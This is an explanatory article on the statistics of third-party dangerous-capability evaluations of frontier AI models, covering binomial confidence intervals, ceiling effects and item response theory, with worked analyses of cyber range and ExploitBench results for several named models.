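# Telling frontier AI models apart when they score near the top of outside dangerous capability tests

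## What a test score can tell apart, and what a ceiling hides

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping people make biological weapons. Developers run these tests on their own models. When an outside body runs them, they are called third-party evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested frontier models (the most capable of their day) since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. METR, a non-profit research organisation, and Irregular, a security company, do similar work.

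A test consists of items, each a question or a task. The headline result is usually a solve rate, the share of attempts in which a model completes an item. Two models that solve everything, or nearly everything, get about the same score. They may be equally capable, but the evaluator may also have made too few attempts to detect a real difference, or the items may have been so easy for both models that even a large difference in capability would barely change the score. Each of these two problems has its own remedy, which does little for the other.

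### Ranking models and judging thresholds

How much a tie matters depends on what the evaluator wants the score for. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends settling an evaluation's purpose first. Two purposes it mentions are comparing different models' capabilities and assessing a single model's cyber misuse risk. Comparing models means ranking them, while risk assessment often means deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards apply.

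OpenAI, for instance, defines a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. The definition involves no comparison with other models. In December 2026, UK AISI said that two OpenAI models' results on its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network that a model must attack in many linked steps) supported a Critical rating for both. The models had solved the range in every completed run, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

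A US evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 uses scores both to show that a model has a capability and to compare it with other models. NIST reported that Kimi K3 completed an older UK cyber range, "The Last Ones", in one of ten attempts, and concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has initial access. One success is strong evidence of that capability because a model is unlikely to complete a 32-step attack by luck. NIST also noted that the most capable models in earlier testing had solved the range in six and seven of ten attempts. Ranking the models would require knowing their underlying success rates, which ten attempts can estimate only roughly.

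A test that no longer separates the best models can still support a threshold judgement, provided its items are about as hard as the threshold or harder. A perfect score on much easier items doesn't show whether a model has reached the threshold, and neither does failure on much harder ones. Methods for ranking models are less settled. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for CAISI's research blog, Keller, Steed and Bergman say that practitioners still need valid ways to rank models. They also treat it as an open question how a procedure for comparing several models should differ from one for testing a single model.

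### Too few attempts

The models with six and seven successes in ten were tested on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through it. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, so evaluators make few runs, commonly ten per model.

If a model makes ten independent attempts at a task with the same chance of success each time, its number of successes follows a binomial distribution. An exact binomial interval contains every true solve rate that the record does not rule out. At the usual 95% level, an evaluator rules out a low rate if a model with that rate would do at least as well as the record less than 2.5% of the time, and rules out a high rate if a model with that rate would do at least as badly less than 2.5% of the time. The interval runs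 from about 26% to 88% for six successes in ten and from about 35% to 93% for seven, so the two mostly overlap. If the true rates were 60% and 70%, an evaluator would need about 350 attempts per model to detect the difference reliably, according to the standard sample-size formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power).

A perfect record makes the calculation especially simple. A model with true solve rate p succeeds n times in n attempts with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.025 and solving for p gives the lower limit:

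p = 0.025^(1/n)

For ten successes in ten runs, the lower limit on the true solve rate is 0.025^(1/10), or about 69%. A model with that solve rate fails almost a third of the time, but will still succeed in all ten runs about once in every forty sets of ten. Thirty successes in thirty runs raise the limit to 88%, and a hundred in a hundred raise it to 96%. By the same calculation, zero successes in ten runs are compatible with a true solve rate as high as 31%.

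The exact interval matters here because the more familiar formula works well enough for mid-range scores over hundreds of items but is unreliable for near-perfect scores. That formula puts the standard error of a score s over n items at √(s(1 − s)/n), which is zero when s equals 1. An evaluator who used it would wrongly report ten successes in ten runs as a solve rate of 100% with no uncertainty. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula to study 60 benchmarks, or standard test sets, and has to add a small constant to keep its calculations stable for near-perfect scores.

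If a tie comes from too few attempts, evaluators can resolve it by running more. The network's guide recommends several trials per item and a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many items a comparison needs. Evaluators can also record which step a model reaches in each attempt, which can separate two models that both usually fail to finish. On "The Last Ones", NIST found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11.

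Ten runs on one range are still ten attempts at a single item. The binomial interval applies only to the model's solve rate on that range. More runs narrow it, but they can't show how the model would do on a different range. If an oddity of the range suits a model, it will help the model in all ten runs. This is why the network's guide treats the number and variety of items separately from the number of trials.

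### Items too easy or too hard

A ceiling effect, or saturation, occurs when scores bunch near the maximum, so the test no longer separates the strongest models. A floor effect occurs when scores bunch near zero, so the test does not separate the models that fail it. The network's guide warns evaluators of frontier models to check for saturation before adopting a test, and says that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are useless for comparing models.

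Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in the hardest tier of one test set, although Astra was well ahead on the easier tiers. Both models scored zero on the hardest tier, which is the floor, so that tier alone would have shown a tie.

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common such ties are among general benchmarks. They distinguish saturation, in which the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, from stagnation, in which they are indistinguishable but still some way below it. Stagnation may reflect a shared limit of current models, a noisy test or faulty items, and a new kind of model can end it. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. They converted this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which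 equals 1 when there is no gap. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the gap was no more than about 0.6 standard errors.

The figure of 29 is less certain than it looks. The index does not check how high the scores are, so a benchmark on which models cluster tightly at middling scores also counts as saturated. The standard errors also depend on a convention. Akhtar and colleagues calculated them using the square root of the number of items in each benchmark, so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate. When they used the full number instead, the benchmarks kept much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five grades, so the order is more reliable than the count. One of their more robust findings is that benchmarks with more items separate the top models better, as sampling theory predicts.

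Adding more items helps less when all of them are far too easy. If two models both solve an item nearly every time, repeating it produces only a handful of failures for each, and the comparison depends on those failures, some of which will have nothing to do with capability. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 8.8% of the items in GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics problems, contained errors, including ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and a grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Removing the faulty items moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second among eleven models. When the leading models score around 94%, errors on this scale are enough to determine their ranking.

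A total score doesn't show any of this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that only item-by-item results can show whether items separate models, and that evaluators routinely discard those results after computing the total. Psychologists and educational testers met the same problem long ago, and their main tool for it is item response theory.

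### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that jointly estimate test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties. Truong and colleagues trace it to the work of D. N. Lawley in the 1940s and of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. IRT uses a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for success or failure. In AI evaluation, the test-takers are AI models. An average score treats every item alike. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) notes that IRT instead explicitly represents how the test-taker and the question interact.

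Ability, written θ, is a quantity that nobody observes directly. The statistician infers it from the pattern of successes and failures. Difficulty, written δ, places each item on the same scale. In the simplest version, which Rasch introduced and which goes by the name of the one-parameter or 1PL model, the probability p of success depends only on the difference between them:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

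The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In the 1PL model, an item's difficulty is the ability at which p, the probability of success, is 50%. A test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, two units above 88%, three units 95% and four units 98%. Each further unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, but the probability rises by less each time as it approaches 100%. The same mathematics underlies a standard method for rating sports teams from their match results, according to course notes from the University of Minnesota. In a test, the model and the item take the place of the two teams.

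The two-parameter or 2PL model adds discrimination, written a, which sets how sharply success on an item rises with ability:

p = σ(a(θ − δ))

When *a* is 1, this is the 1PL model again. A large *a* makes the curve steep, so test-takers slightly below the item's difficulty usually fail and those slightly above it usually succeed. A small *a* makes the curve flat, so success on the item reveals little about who is stronger. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, credit the 2PL model to the psychometrician Frederic Lord (1952) and the statistician Allan Birnbaum (1968). When they applied the 2PL model to language models, they found that many of the items with low discrimination (a small *a*) were mislabelled.

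To estimate a model's ability, statisticians calculate how probable its exact record would be at each possible value of θ. This probability is called the likelihood. If the item difficulties are known, it is the product of one factor per item, p for each item the model solved and 1 − p for each item it failed. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that makes this product largest. In the 1PL model, this is the ability at which the expected number of solved items equals the actual number.

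The 1PL model, the simplest form of item response theory, gives two AI models the same ability score if they solve the same number of items on the same test, even if they solve different items. The 2PL model can sometimes break the tie because it weights each success by the item's discrimination, so the AI model that solved the more discriminating items ranks higher. But if both solved every item, their records are identical and no formula can separate them.

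A perfect record also has no finite maximum-likelihood ability. At any finite θ, every p is below 1, so the expected score is below the maximum. Raising θ always brings it closer, so the likelihood keeps increasing without reaching a peak. For a record of only failures, the likelihood keeps increasing as θ falls towards minus infinity. Fischer's *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum-Likelihood Estimates in the Rasch Model* gives the general conditions for the estimates to exist when abilities and difficulties are both unknown.

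Software usually relies on a convention to report an ability for a perfect score. According to Winsteps' help page *Xtreme (extreme score adjustment)*, the program moves an extreme score inwards by 0.3 of a point and estimates ability from the adjusted score. A perfect 30 on 30 items of difficulty 0 becomes 29.7, which gives an ability of about 4.6. A perfect 10 on ten such items becomes 9.7, which gives about 3.5. Two models with perfect scores therefore end up more than a unit apart because one took a longer test. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* defends such adjustments by arguing that people are given tests relevant to them, so a perfect scorer's ability is probably only slightly above the test's range. That assumption is sensible for a school examination, but there is much less reason to make it when an evaluator gives last year's hacking test to this year's model.

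We can set a lower limit on the model's ability without that assumption. By the binomial calculation, thirty successes in thirty attempts imply a solve rate of at least 88%, which on items of difficulty 0 corresponds to an ability of at least about 2. The perfect score sets no upper limit.

### How much an item can reveal

In this theory, an item's information is the amount by which it narrows the estimate of ability at a given ability level. In the 1PL model it equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain, because a predictable outcome adds little to the estimate. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

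Suppose a weaker model with θ = 3 and a stronger one with θ = 4 take several 30-item tests, each made up of equally difficult items.

| Difficulty of the 30 items | Expected solves, θ = 3 | Expected solves, θ = 4 | Information per item at θ = 4 | Approximate standard error at θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 0.018 | 1.37 |
| δ = 3.5 | 11.3 | 18.7 | 0.235 | 0.38 |
| δ = 4 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 0.250 | 0.37 |
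| δ = 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 1.37 |

The two models differ in ability by one unit on every test, but that gap produces a score difference of less than one item out of 30 on the easiest test and more than seven on the test with δ = 3.5. On the easiest test, the stronger model has a 58% chance of a perfect score and the weaker model has a 23% chance. The weaker model would tie or beat the stronger one in about four comparisons out of ten on that test, and in roughly one out of thirty on the test with δ = 3.5. The test with δ = 8 is as uninformative as the easiest one because both models score near the floor. They fail nearly every item, and the stronger model leads by a fraction of an item.

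The same arithmetic gives the number of extra attempts needed to make up for a ceiling. For the stronger model, an item of difficulty 4 carries about 14 times as much information as an item of difficulty 0, and it would take some 400 of these easy items to match 30 items of difficulty 3.5. To separate the two models reliably, an evaluator would need around 570 attempts per model on the easy items (solve rates of 95.3% against 98.2%), but only around 60 on the items of difficulty 3.5 (38% against 62%). More attempts at easy items can therefore help a little in theory, but in practice cyber ranges take hours to run and test sets contain a few per cent of faulty items, so the signal in the last few failures takes too long to collect and is too easily corrupted.

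A test made of highly discriminating items works well over a narrow range of ability, but its precision drops abruptly outside that range. Hofmann and colleagues give the information of a 2PL item as a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the probability of success. Information peaks at a²/4, where ability equals difficulty, so an item with a = 2 is four times as informative as one with a = 1 for a model at exactly that level. For a model four units above it, the item with a = 2 is about 13 times less informative than the other, because success is even closer to certain.

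Educational testers respond to this with adaptive tests, which choose each item based on the test-taker's performance so far. Hofmann and colleagues applied the method to language models. In a simulated training run, they found that the most informative items in one benchmark shifted from very easy at the start of training to very difficult at the end. Truong and colleagues report that on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark of 4,985 items, adaptive selection reached 95% reliability with about 31 items, while random selection had not reached it after 50. The method did worse when it had only 1% of the items to choose from, and they conclude that the variety of the item bank matters as well as the way of choosing from it. No selection rule can pick an item of difficulty 4 from a bank that stops at 2, and at the frontier of dangerous capabilities, the hard items often don't exist yet.

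### Three ways to set an item's difficulty

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows how hard the items are. The simplest approach is to have experts label them. Irregular, for instance, sorts the challenges in its FrontierCyber test set into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite tiers. Experts can label an item before any model has attempted it, so an evaluator can use the labels to build a test that includes items too hard for current models. But the labels only rank the tiers, without showing how much harder one is than the next, and the ranking may not hold for models. For example, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of Irregular's Hard challenges and 30% of its Medium ones.

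Human completion time gives a finer scale. AISI, for example, rates the difficulty of "The Last Ones" at 20 expert hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how the institute also tracks progress with time horizons, which measure a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks, in human expert time, that it can complete at a stated success rate. Policymakers understand hours, and hours allow comparison between very different kinds of tasks. But they are expensive to measure, and evaluators often estimate them for long tasks. The scale also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for a model, which is plausible on average but can be badly wrong for any single task.

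The third source of difficulty estimates is the models' own results, which item response theory uses. An item that strong models solve and weak ones fail gets a high difficulty, whatever experts thought of it. In its 2026 report AI 800-3, NIST used a related family of statistical models to estimate item difficulties from the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. CAISI uses a 1PL model to put AI models on a common scale. Hofmann and colleagues estimated their item parameters from the results of 102 language models. The method needs no human baseline, but it needs many models and many shared items. It also relies on assumptions about ability, such as that a single number can summarise it, and some researchers doubt that these assumptions hold for AI.

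Estimating difficulty from models' results also fails where a frontier evaluator most needs it. If every model has solved an item, or none has, its difficulty has no finite estimate, for the same reason that a perfect scorer's ability has none. For the Elite challenges that neither of Irregular's models solved, the results show only that the challenges' difficulty exceeds the two models' ability. Until a model solves one, an evaluator has to use expert labels or human completion times to estimate by how much.

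## Two models that solved the UK's hardest cyber range in every run

AISI ran into this problem with Zero Energy, the hardest cyber range it has built. When it first tested AI models on the range in late 2026, it had no earlier results and had to estimate the range's difficulty from its own judgement. Two of the first three models solved the range in every run. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote afterwards that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

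The results appeared on 1 December in the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and an accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI and the US security company SpecterOps built the range, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. The models' only goal was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and they received no advice on how to do it.

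In earlier ranges from the AI Security Institute (AISI), experts had arranged the machines and their weaknesses into a chain of steps from first access to the goal, and the ranges lacked the defences of a well-protected company. In April 2026, AISI reported on one of these ranges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and warned that undefended test environments would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and experts did not build a route to the goal into it.

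The builders of The Last Ones, the 32-step range described earlier, knew that a solution existed. Zero Energy has no planted route. Its builders designed the network to be secure and left the models to look for a way through. If every model had failed, nobody could have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no flaw they could use. Once the two Astra models succeeded and showed that the range has a solution, another model's failures became evidence about that model's ability.

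AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The first figure is the time it took to build the test and the second is the time it took to pass it, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that some coverage set them side by side, as if the model had done five months of human work in an afternoon. A comparison with human work would require knowing how long a human attacker would need to complete the range. That figure could also be compared with the 20 hours an expert would need for The Last Ones. AISI describes Zero Energy as significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference.

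### Two perfect records

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its completed runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11. By the binomial calculation explained earlier, these results are compatible with true solve rates as low as about 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models may be close to 100%, or one may be noticeably less reliable than the other. If GPT-6 Astra failed one run in ten, it would still have about a 31% chance of solving the range 11 times in a row.

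GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an infrastructure fault cut it short. AISI excluded that run, which is right if the fault was unrelated to the model, as AISI says it was. If AISI had counted it as a failure, the record would have been 11 in 12 and the lower limit would have dropped to about 62%. Such faults are also more likely to interrupt the slower of the two models, because its runs take longer.

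The third model, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. Even three failures in three attempts would be enough to separate it from the Astra models' perfect records. They would cap Sol's true solve rate at about 71%, just below the lower limits of both Astra models.

The 1PL model, which predicts success from the gap between a model's ability and an item's difficulty, helps explain why the range separates Sol from the Astra models but doesn't separate the Astra models from each other. Zero Energy is a single item with a single difficulty, and that difficulty lies between Sol's ability and the abilities of the two Astra models, so Sol had very different results from the other two. A solve rate of at least 74% puts GPT-6.2 Astra at least 1.0 unit above the difficulty, and a rate of at least 72% puts GPT-6 Astra at least 0.9 units above it. Ten failures in ten attempts would put Sol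 at least 0.8 units below it. Successes alone set no upper limit on how far above the difficulty the Astra models are. One could be three units above and the other six, and they would still be more likely than not to produce these two perfect records.

The all-or-nothing scoring also hides differences, because a run counts the same whether the model goes almost straight to the goal or gets there after days of failed attempts.

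### Time and cost per solve

The Astra models did differ in speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model was nearly three times as fast and about 60% cheaper.

Medians of a dozen runs are rough, and runs by the same model vary a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, at an estimated $50, took about a third of its median time. An evaluator would need the times of the individual runs to judge how far the two models overlap. But the comparison avoids a common bias because both models solved the range in every completed run. When a model fails some runs, its median solve time covers only the successful ones, so a model that succeeds only when it finds a quick route can look faster than one that also succeeds by slower routes.

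Some of the gap in cost and time may not reflect hacking ability. Cost depends on the price per token, which a developer can cut without changing the model. Time depends on how quickly the developer's servers produce text. Token counts avoid both problems, but Zorz gives one only for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median run used 73.1 million tokens. Even then, a model might use fewer tokens only because it writes more briefly.

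There is still a good case for treating cheaper success as a sign of capability, because every test has a budget, and a model that succeeds at lower cost can succeed in more runs before the budget runs out. Suppose AISI had stopped every run at $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, and the models had otherwise behaved as they did. GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved the range in about half of its runs. GPT-6 Astra would have solved it in fewer than half, and possibly in very few, so the two models would probably not have tied.

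AISI uses this effect in another test, a suite of shorter hacking tasks. It reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, and that without the cap success rates are too high for it to calculate time horizons. Budgets also affect results at the bottom of the scale. AISI says Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so even the clear gap between Sol and the Astra models may depend on the test settings.

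Psychologists distinguish speed tests, which measure how much a person gets through in a limited time, from power tests, which allow ample time and measure how hard a problem the person can solve. On Zero Energy, the only evidence of a difference between the Astra models is the kind a speed test gives. It suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra would do better than GPT-6 Astra on this range under a tight budget. It doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve a harder range that GPT-6 Astra couldn't solve however large its budget, although a model that wastes less effort may well have an advantage there too.

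How much the saving matters for risk depends on the attacker. Someone set on entering one valuable research network would hardly care whether the attempt cost $168 or $429. An attacker working through a long list of companies could target about two and a half times as many for the same money with the cheaper model.

### Test conditions and the planned redesign

AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. This is the right way to measure capability, because with safeguards on, a model that refused a task it could do would be scored as failing it. Because the safeguards were off, the results don't show what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

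Automated security software protected the simulated network, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access once somebody noticed. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that a small network offers fewer ways in but is easier to navigate. Zorz lists further limits from AISI's report: the goal was narrow, one group of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems' security updates predated September 2026. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

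A configuration error matters more for comparing the models. It gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The error did not obviously favour one Astra model over the other, but it probably made the range easier for both. If they had needed to break in from outside, one or both might have failed some runs, and those failures could have revealed a difference between them.

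In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. In item response theory terms, this turns one item into two, and the outside start should be harder because the model must also break in. If a model always succeeded from the foothold but only half the time from outside, AISI would know roughly how capable it is and that breaking in is what limits it. If the Astra models solve both versions in every run, they will tie again. AISI also plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy. So far it has run only OpenAI's, so the results can't be used to compare companies.

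AISI says readers should treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning a minimum. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve on them. But the minimum holds only for this network under these conditions. The models could do worse against a company with a security team on watch, which is probably a harder target.

The tie between the Astra models hardly affects AISI's view that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. Zero Energy is relevant to the part of OpenAI's definition that concerns new kinds of attack on hardened targets. AISI reports that both models treated the range as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. This evidence comes from what the models did during the runs and could not be inferred from the solve rate alone. The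 range provides much less evidence about the other part of the definition, which concerns unknown flaws in many critical systems.

In all 23 completed runs, the two models got past controls that security specialists had designed and reviewed. But the network had no active defenders and had an accidental foothold, so the runs are somewhat weaker evidence that the models can defeat a hardened target, especially at the stage of breaking in. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below the other two, so the range results separate Sol from them just as the company's own ratings do.

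### The Last Ones: a tie below the ceiling

In the spring of 2026, two models tied on The Last Ones, well below the maximum score. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then matched that result. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's finding that the two had a similar level of cyberattack capability.

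The range alone only weakly supports that finding. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The two models could have the same true solve rate, or one could solve the range three times as often as the other (45% against 15%, for example).

AISI soon received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later version of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The first checkpoint had solved it in 3 of 10, but if the two were equally capable, nine successes in twenty runs would still be split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time. AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, centres on operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. It provides additional evidence of improvement, because the first checkpoint could not complete it and the newer one solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

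The table gives the interval for each record and converts it to ability on the 1PL scale, measured relative to the difficulty of that record's cyber range.

| Range | Model | Solves | 95% interval for the solve rate | Ability relative to the range's difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | at least 1.0 above |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% | at least 0.9 above |
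| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 2.6 below to 0.6 above |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 2.6 below to 0.6 above |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 1.0 below to 2.0 above |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 2.6 below to 0.6 above |

The solve-rate intervals for The Last Ones are wider than those for Zero Energy, but they put both an upper and a lower bound on the models' abilities. More runs would narrow them at a reasonable cost. If two models had true solve rates of 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 40 attempts per model to detect the difference reliably, compared with around 570 in the earlier example of two models near the ceiling. Running both Astra models that many times on Zero Energy would cost roughly $340,000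 at their median prices.

Since most attempts at The Last Ones failed, AISI also scored partial progress. It counted how many of the 32 steps a model completed in each attempt and plotted the average against tokens used. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model and the next best at the time, averaged 16 and never finished. Counting only full solves would have given Opus 4.6 a score of zero, the same as models that completed very few steps.

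This average combines complete and incomplete runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 usually completed. Much of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three complete runs.

The steps also form a chain, so a model that gets stuck never attempts the later ones. The first checkpoint, for example, got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, and AISI cautioned that its failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. A step count is therefore not equivalent to scores on 32 separate items. Step counts are most useful for comparing models that fail at different points. They can't separate the Astra models, which reached the goal of Zero Energy in every completed run. Steps would also be harder to define on Zero Energy, because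 its builders set no particular route.

The two models that tied at 3 in 10 on The Last Ones already scored close to the maximum on AISI's suite of shorter tasks. AISI estimates that only six tasks in that suite would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. Their results on those six tasks were much like the Astra models' results on Zero Energy, while both could still have scored higher on The Last Ones.

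The last column of the table can't be used to rank models across ranges, because it gives each model's ability relative to the difficulty of the range it was tested on. A model one unit above the difficulty of Zero Energy may be far stronger than a model two units above the difficulty of The Last Ones, but how much stronger depends on the gap in difficulty between the two ranges, which AISI can't yet quantify. To estimate that gap from models' results, AISI would need models that solve each range in some runs and fail in others, but each of the three models it ran on Zero Energy solved it either every time or never.

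## GPT-6 Astra on two tests of hacking skill, ExploitBench and FrontierCyber

A cyber range is a single item that a model either solves or fails, while ExploitBench has 41 items and FrontierCyber has 226, so a model can solve only some of them. GPT-6 Astra took both tests before OpenAI released it in September 2026. It got the maximum score on ExploitBench, but neither Astra nor its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved any of the hardest challenges on FrontierCyber.

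Outside researchers designed ExploitBench, but OpenAI ran it on its own model, so the perfect score is not a third-party result. Irregular ran FrontierCyber by arrangement with OpenAI. The results appeared on release day in OpenAI's system card, its report on the model's capabilities and safety, so Irregular must have had access to the model before then. Irregular works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

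### Partial credit on ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each vulnerability, the model receives a description and the patch that fixed it, and has to develop a working attack. Lee and Brumley both work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works at Bugcrowd, a security company that builds training environments for frontier models.

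The test divides this work into 16 capability flags. A model can earn two flags for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the fault, four for gaining limited control inside the engine's protective sandbox, five for extending that control beyond the sandbox, and two for taking over the program. The highest flag is full code execution, or running code of the attacker's choosing. Automated checks award the flags and change their secret values every round, so a model can't earn one by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

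Lee and Brumley gave nine models three attempts at each vulnerability and credited a model with every flag it earned in any attempt. For five of these models, the table gives the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which the model reached each stage.

| Model | Triggered the fault | Limited control | Control beyond the sandbox | Full code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
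| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test counted only full code execution, the last four models in the table would tie at zero with the four models not shown. The earlier stages work like easier test items, closer to these models' abilities, and scoring them shows a wide gap between GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5.

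The order of the models can depend on how the evaluator weights the stages. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained limited control on more vulnerabilities than GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.5 got beyond the sandbox on two, which Gemini never did. If every flag counts equally, a model that triggers every fault but never gains any control scores 5 out of 16, or 31%. Each stage also makes the next one possible, so 16 flags provide less information than 16 separate tasks would.

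Like step counts on a cyber range, partial credit only breaks ties among models that fall short of the goal.

### What OpenAI's 100% measures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the formula behind the perfect score. OpenAI made five attempts at each vulnerability, pooled the flags from all five, divided the total by 16, and averaged the results over the 41 vulnerabilities. If any attempt achieved full code execution, the vulnerability counted as 100%. This rule is sensible because the original test ends an attempt at full code execution, so a model that got there directly could otherwise score lower than one that collected more flags on the way.

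The 100% therefore means that Astra achieved full code execution on every vulnerability at least once in five attempts, which is much easier than succeeding every time. A model that failed half of its attempts would fail all five on a given vulnerability only about 3% of the time, and would have a 27% chance of a perfect score on all 41. If the success rate is the same for every vulnerability, Astra's score is compatible with a rate as low as 39% per attempt, by the same reasoning as for the perfect records on Zero Energy.

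Pooling several attempts at each task can raise a model's score. In OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Pooling can also reverse the ranking of models that score near the maximum. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved all 22 of a set of short tasks at least once. Astra later solved only 20 of 22 at least once, although Irregular found that Astra's average success rate was at least as high as Sol's in all three categories.

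Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, a setting that limits how much a model works through a problem. Because the score could not go higher, ExploitBench can't show whether more effort makes Astra better at hacking.

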